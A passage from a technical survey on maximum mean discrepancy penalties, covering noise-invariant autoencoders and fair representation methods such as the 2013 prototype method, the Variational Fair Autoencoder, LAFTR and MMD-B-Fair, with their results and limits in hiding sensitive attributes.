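|---|---|
| Plain | 78.6% |
| Denoising | 82.5% |
| Contractive | 77.9% |
| Plain with MMD | 61.1% |
| Denoising with MMD | 72.9% |

The penalty cut the SVM's advantage over guessing from 28.6 points to 11.1, so it removed much but not all of the information about noise. The denoising autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the clean image from the noisy one, did worst. This surprised Li and colleagues, but the training objective allows it because the decoder can map two different codes to the same clean image.

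The test favours the MMD penalty because the penalty trains the codes to pass almost this same comparison. Low scores are also easy to get by discarding information, since identical codes for every image would score a perfect 50%. Li and colleagues guarded against this by choosing settings that minimised the error in reconstructing clean images from noisy ones, but they did not report those errors or test whether the codes still identified the digits.

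The contractive autoencoder has a closer mathematical link to MMD. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, penalise the squared derivatives of the code with respect to the input, so that small changes to an image barely change its code. Let $c(x)$ be the code of an image $x$, and let $x^{(i)}$ be the same image with pixel $i$ changed by a small amount $\epsilon$. Each code entry $c_j$ then changes by approximately $\epsilon$ times its derivative with respect to that pixel. Squaring these changes and summing over all pixels and code entries gives

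$$\sum_{i}\|c(x^{(i)})-c(x)\|^2\approx\epsilon^2\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side is the contractive penalty, up to the constant $\epsilon^2$. The left-hand side adds up squared distances between the codes of clean and altered images. Li and colleagues therefore interpret the contractive penalty as an MMD with a linear kernel.

This is exact only if each set contains a single code. For larger sets, the contractive penalty is stricter, because it compares each image with its own altered copy, while MMD compares the two sets as a whole. If noise swapped the codes of two images, the MMD would be zero even though both codes had moved.

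In the experiment, the contractive autoencoder scored almost the same as the plain one, largely because tuning selected a weak contraction penalty. Stronger penalties made the reconstructions worse. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the penalty is designed for tiny changes, while the noise erased whole pixels.

### A small generator

In the last experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small forerunner of the GMMN on 1,000 MNIST digits. The generator turned 32 random numbers into an image through two hidden layers of 64 and 128 units, and the MMD used a single Gaussian kernel. They drew new random inputs only once every 200 updates, whereas the full GMMN of 2015 used new ones at every step.

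The evidence is a page of samples and a picture of some of the network's weights. Li and colleagues judged the samples realistic but gave no score and no comparison with a GAN.

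## Can the same penalty remove a sensitive attribute?

Zemel was working on this problem before either MMD paper. A bank's records still contain information about sex after the column for it is deleted, because other columns, such as occupation or marital status, are correlated with it. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) therefore proposed computing new features that keep as much information as possible about a person except membership of a protected group. An impartial party would compute the features, and vendors would then train any classifiers they like on them. This is harder than making one classifier fair, because the features have to ensure fairness even for classifiers that do not exist yet.

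### Prototypes with equal averages

The 2013 method describes each person by closeness to $K$ prototypes, which are points that training places among the data. Person $n$, with data $x_n$, belongs to prototype $v_k$ with probability

$$M_{n,k} = \frac{\exp(-d(x_n, v_k))}{\sum_{j}\exp(-d(x_n, v_j))}$$

where $d$ is a weighted squared distance. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. Two of them keep the features useful: the error in reconstructing a person's data from the prototypes, and the error in predicting the label. The third is the fairness penalty,

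$$L_z = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\bar M_k^{+}-\bar M_k^{-}\right|$$

where $\bar M_k^{+}$ is the average assignment to prototype $k$ inside the protected group and $\bar M_k^{-}$ is the average outside it. This is close to an MMD with a linear kernel, with absolute differences in place of squared ones.

The model's prediction is a weighted sum of a person's assignments to prototypes, so if two groups have equal average assignments, their average predictions are also equal. On the Adult dataset (census records, with income above $50,000 as the label), the two groups' average assignments differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. Zemel and colleagues also took features that hid gender and used them to predict age, a task not used in training. Compared with a predictor that used the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions fell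 by more than 97%.

But equal averages can still reveal the group. Suppose there are two prototypes, and the assignments to the first are again {0, 1} for the two people in group A and {0.5, 0.5} for the two in group B. The averages match, so the penalty is zero, but anyone who sees a 0.5 knows that the person is from group B. The predictions can be unfair too. If the score is the assignment to the first prototype, a lender who approves scores above 0.6 approves half of group A and nobody in group B, even though both groups average 0.5. Louizos and colleagues pointed out this kind of leak in 2015.

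The leak disappears if a computer draws one prototype at random for each person and passes on only its number, because both groups then receive each prototype equally often. Zemel and colleagues claimed that their features had "essentially forgotten" the group. This is correct for the drawn number, but in the age experiment they passed on the probabilities themselves. Their direct check for leaks used a linear predictor, which cannot detect a difference like the one between probabilities of 0 or 1 and probabilities of 0.5.

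### From the 2015 proposal to the fair autoencoder

The 2013 paper ended with the hope of learning "distributed" representations, in which many numbers jointly describe a person, as in the hidden layer of a network. On the last page of *Generative Moment Matching Networks*, Li and colleagues proposed using MMD to train a distributed representation whose statistics do not change with the sensitive attribute, and extending this to other known biases. With a Gaussian kernel, the penalty would no longer be zero in the example above. They had already applied such a penalty to hidden layers in 2014, but had not yet tested it on a personal attribute.

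Louizos and colleagues, who included Li, Swersky and Zemel, ran that test later in 2015 with the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE). It builds on the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of the code and then draws the code at random. In the VFAE, both the encoder and the decoder also receive the sensitive attribute $s$. In the basic version, training maximises, for each person $x$ with code $z$,

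$$E\left[\log p(x \mid z, s)\right] - \text{KL}\left(q(z \mid x, s)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's distribution of codes, $q$, lies from a prior $p(z)$. The prior is the same standard Gaussian for everyone, so the model assumes that code and attribute are independent. Repeating the attribute in the code would increase the divergence but would not improve reconstruction, because the decoder already has the attribute.

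This version can throw away too much. If the label is correlated with the attribute, the code may lose what a classifier needs. Louizos and colleagues therefore train a classifier to predict the label from the code at the same time, and add a second layer of codes for variation that the label does not explain. But that lets the attribute back in. If more men than women in the data earn over $50,000, a code that predicts income also carries some information about sex. The MMD term counters this leak:

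$$F_{\text{VFAE}} = F_{\text{VAE}} - \beta\,\text{MMD}^2(Z_{s=0}, Z_{s=1})$$

$F_{\text{VAE}}$ is the objective without the penalty, $Z_{s=0}$ and $Z_{s=1}$ are the two groups' codes, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With more than two groups, the penalty compares each group's codes with everyone's, much as in the 2014 paper.

To compute the MMD, Louizos and colleagues replaced the Gaussian kernel with 500 random cosine features per code, whose products approximate it. The work then grows in proportion to the batch size instead of its square. (Their batches held only 100 examples, which makes 50,000 feature values against 4,950 distinct pairs, so the saving would show only with much larger batches.)

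### What the autoencoder removed

Louizos and colleagues used the three datasets from the 2013 paper: German (credit ratings of 1,000 people), Adult (45,222 people) and Health (hospital admissions of 147,473 patients). To measure leakage, they trained logistic regression and a random forest, a more flexible classifier, to predict the attribute from the code. They compared the VFAE with the 2013 method and with the same autoencoder without the MMD term.

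On the Adult dataset, the 2013 method predicted income most accurately and had the lowest discrimination, meaning the smallest gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. But the random forest could recover the sensitive attribute from that method's representation. The VFAE hid the attribute best while keeping most of its predictive accuracy, and adding the MMD term reduced discrimination considerably.

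The paper is slightly unclear about which attribute was sensitive in each dataset. Its text lists age for Adult and gender for German, but a figure caption labels Adult's groups as males and females. The 2013 paper uses gender for Adult and age for German, so the text has probably swapped them.

On German, neither classifier recovered the attribute from any method's representation, though the 2013 method still discriminated more than the two autoencoders. On Health, only 15% of patients went to hospital, and every model predicted "no admission" for everyone. Identical predictions automatically satisfy demographic parity, so the methods can be compared only on leakage. Both classifiers could detect age in the codes of the autoencoder without MMD, but only the random forest could detect it with the MMD term or the 2013 method.

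Louizos and colleagues also returned to the Amazon reviews and the Yale B faces of the 2014 workshop paper.

| Representation | Factor to recover | Chance | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw face images | Lighting | 20% | 95.2% | 96.1% |
| VFAE codes of faces | Lighting | 20% | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| VFAE codes of reviews (12 tasks) | Product category | 50% | 53.3–56.2% | 56.2–59.9% |

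Much of the lighting information remained. Logistic regression can beat guessing only if the groups' average codes differ, so the penalty did not fully match even the means. Accuracy at identifying the faces still rose to 84.6%, from 82% for the 2014 network.

The VFAE beat an adversarial network by Ganin and colleagues on nine of the twelve review tasks. Its average accuracy on sentiment was 78.4%, nearly the same as the 78.3% that the much simpler 2014 network achieved, although the two papers may have prepared the text differently.

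### Does a small MMD make predictions fair?

If the codes of two groups have exactly the same distribution, any classifier applied to those codes receives the same mix of inputs from each group. It therefore gives both groups positive predictions at the same rate, which is called demographic parity.

A small MMD under one kernel does not guarantee that a classifier will accept both groups at similar rates. MMD compares the groups only through smooth functions, which do not include classifiers with a sharp cut-off. With a very wide kernel, the MMD between {0, 1} and {0.5, 0.5} is close to zero, yet a classifier that accepts only the value 0.5 accepts all of one group and none of the other.

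In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Zemel's group (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) trained an encoder against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation. Their method, LAFTR, brings back the minimax problem that the GMMN had avoided, but the accuracy of the best possible adversary limits how much any classifier's positive rate can differ between the two groups. Any classifier can serve as an adversary if its positive predictions are treated as guesses of one group, so the best possible adversary must separate the groups at least as well as any classifier does. For two equally large groups, an adversary with accuracy $a$ implies that some classifier has a gap of $2a - 1$ between the groups' positive rates. For example, an accuracy of 60% implies a gap of 20 percentage points.

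Madras and colleagues also measured MMD and leakage on the same representations. They used the Health data, with age over 70 as the sensitive attribute. Always guessing the larger age group would be right about 74% of the time. A network with no fairness objective had an MMD of 0.011, and an attacker predicted the age group correctly 78.7% of the time. Another model, whose adversary saw only the final predictions and the true labels, had an MMD of 0.000034, over 300 times smaller, but the attacker's accuracy was still 78.7%. LAFTR had a similar MMD of 0.000027, and the attacker's accuracy was 76.1%.

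The bound holds only for the best possible attacker, but LAFTR trains against one particular network. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) trained new classifiers on LAFTR representations of three datasets, including Health, and recovered the attribute with 100% accuracy even under a strong fairness penalty. The large difference from 76.1% suggests that the result depends heavily on how one trains the encoder and the attacker.

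### The cost when outcomes differ

Even perfect independence has a price if the groups differ in their true outcome rates. Suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of the other repay a loan early, and that a lender wants to predict this. Demographic parity requires the same positive rate $r$ for both groups. In each group, the error rate is at least the difference between $r$ and the true rate, so the two error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ satisfy

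$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1|$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the true rates. Here they add up to at least 20 percentage points. With groups of equal size, accuracy cannot exceed 90%, however good the data are. The same conflict explains the leak in the VFAE: if the label is correlated with the attribute, a code cannot predict the label perfectly and hide the attribute completely.

Zemel and colleagues raised this problem in 2013, using university admissions as their example. They wanted an approach that would force neither equality nor quotas. One alternative is equalised odds, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds even when outcome rates differ. Training can encourage equalised odds by comparing the groups separately for each true outcome, as versions of both LAFTR and MMD-B-Fair do.

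### Minimising the power of a test

Deka and Sutherland kept MMD but changed what training minimises. Their target is the power of an MMD test, which is the probability that the test detects a difference between the groups. The test that they use for this splits the data into $b$ blocks of $B$ samples and averages the MMD estimates from the blocks. Its power is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{b}\,\frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_B}} - t_\alpha\right)$$

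Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, $V_B$ is the variance of one block's estimate, and $t_\alpha$ is 1.64 for a 5% risk of a false alarm. When the MMD is zero, the power equals that 5%. Unlike a raw MMD penalty, the formula measures a difference relative to the noise in its estimate.

Training also maximises the power of a second test, between people with different target labels, and minimises an ordinary classification loss. Power lies between 0 and 1, so neither test can dominate the other. When Deka and Sutherland instead minimised the MMD divided by its standard deviation, the representation hid the attribute perfectly but predicted the target no better than chance.

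They also found that one kernel was not enough, because a network can retain information at a scale that the kernel does not detect. So they used a grid of Gaussian kernels with different widths, much as the GMMN did for a different reason.

With a strong enough penalty, new classifiers could not predict the group more accurately than always guessing the larger one. Deka and Sutherland then ran a stricter check by training a new kernel to tell the groups apart and testing 64 samples at a time. This was far more sensitive than classification accuracy because a test can combine weak evidence from many people, even when no single person's code reveals their group.

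### Replacements for MMD

Two papers from 2025 argue for other distances. In *ReLU integral probability metric and its applications*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that the Gaussian kernel covers too small a class of functions and that its bandwidth is hard to choose. They instead search for the single ReLU unit whose average output differs most between the groups. They prove that if this difference is small, any sufficiently smooth predictor on the representation is close to fair. The guarantee covers more functions than the Gaussian kernel does, but it still doesn't cover predictors with a sharp cut-off.

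Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues (2025), in *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers*, criticise adversarial training as unstable and MMD as an indirect way to achieve fairness. They compare characteristic functions, which are averages of waves $e^{i\langle t,z\rangle}$ over the codes $z$, at randomly drawn frequencies $t$. This is still close to MMD. If the frequencies come from a Gaussian, the expected squared difference between two characteristic functions is exactly the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and the VFAE's random cosine features compute nearly the same thing. The main change is that Sinigaglia and colleagues match each group to a fixed Gaussian instead of matching the groups to each other.

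On the German data, they report an attacker accuracy of 71.7% for the VFAE, against 70% for guessing and 69% for their own method. Even if all 1,000 people were in the test set, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

Their second method matches only means and variances. It deliberately lets the attribute stay in the code, in a form that logistic regression cannot use. This is close to the 2013 idea of equal averages, and in both cases a vendor with a nonlinear classifier may still find the attribute.

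### A large re-test

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on six datasets, fitting models 225,000 times. To look for leaks of the sensitive attribute, they ran automated machine learning, which searches over many types of classifier and their settings, another 110,000 times.

As the fairness penalty grew, prediction of the attribute from VFAE codes fell towards chance. It stayed well above chance at many or all penalty weights for the 2013 prototype method, an adversarial network, and Deep Domain Confusion, which applies an MMD penalty to an ordinary hidden layer. Of the eight methods, Deep Domain Confusion is the closest to the feature networks in *Learning unbiased features*, so an MMD penalty on such a network is probably not enough to hide a personal attribute. Cerrato and colleagues used a software library's version of the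 prototype method, which outputs fixed probabilities instead of drawing a prototype at random. Equal averages do not protect the attribute in this version.

They explain the pattern with a theorem. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, the representation contains exactly as much information about the attribute as the input did. Training can make that information harder to extract, but a good enough attacker can still find it. Adding random noise breaks this rule because two people's codes can then overlap. Coarse rounding breaks it too. Louizos and colleagues had also noticed that predicting from randomly drawn codes, instead of their means, helped hide the attribute.

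In the re-test, the methods that approached chance all used noise or coarse rounding. One of them was a variational autoencoder with no MMD term. The VFAE's success may therefore come more from its random codes than from moment matching, although its own Health results suggest that the MMD term adds something.

The choice of score also matters, because most earlier papers reported attacker accuracy, which can look like guessing when one group is much larger than the other. *AUC* is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, and it doesn't depend on group size. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (2022) found that the gains in hiding the attribute became very small when measured by AUC. Cerrato and colleagues found that the VFAE approached chance on both scores.

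Fair predictions did not reliably indicate low leakage. All eight methods had roughly the same trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity, including those whose representations still revealed the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier can produce this result, because when the label and the attribute are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label badly also treats the groups more alike.
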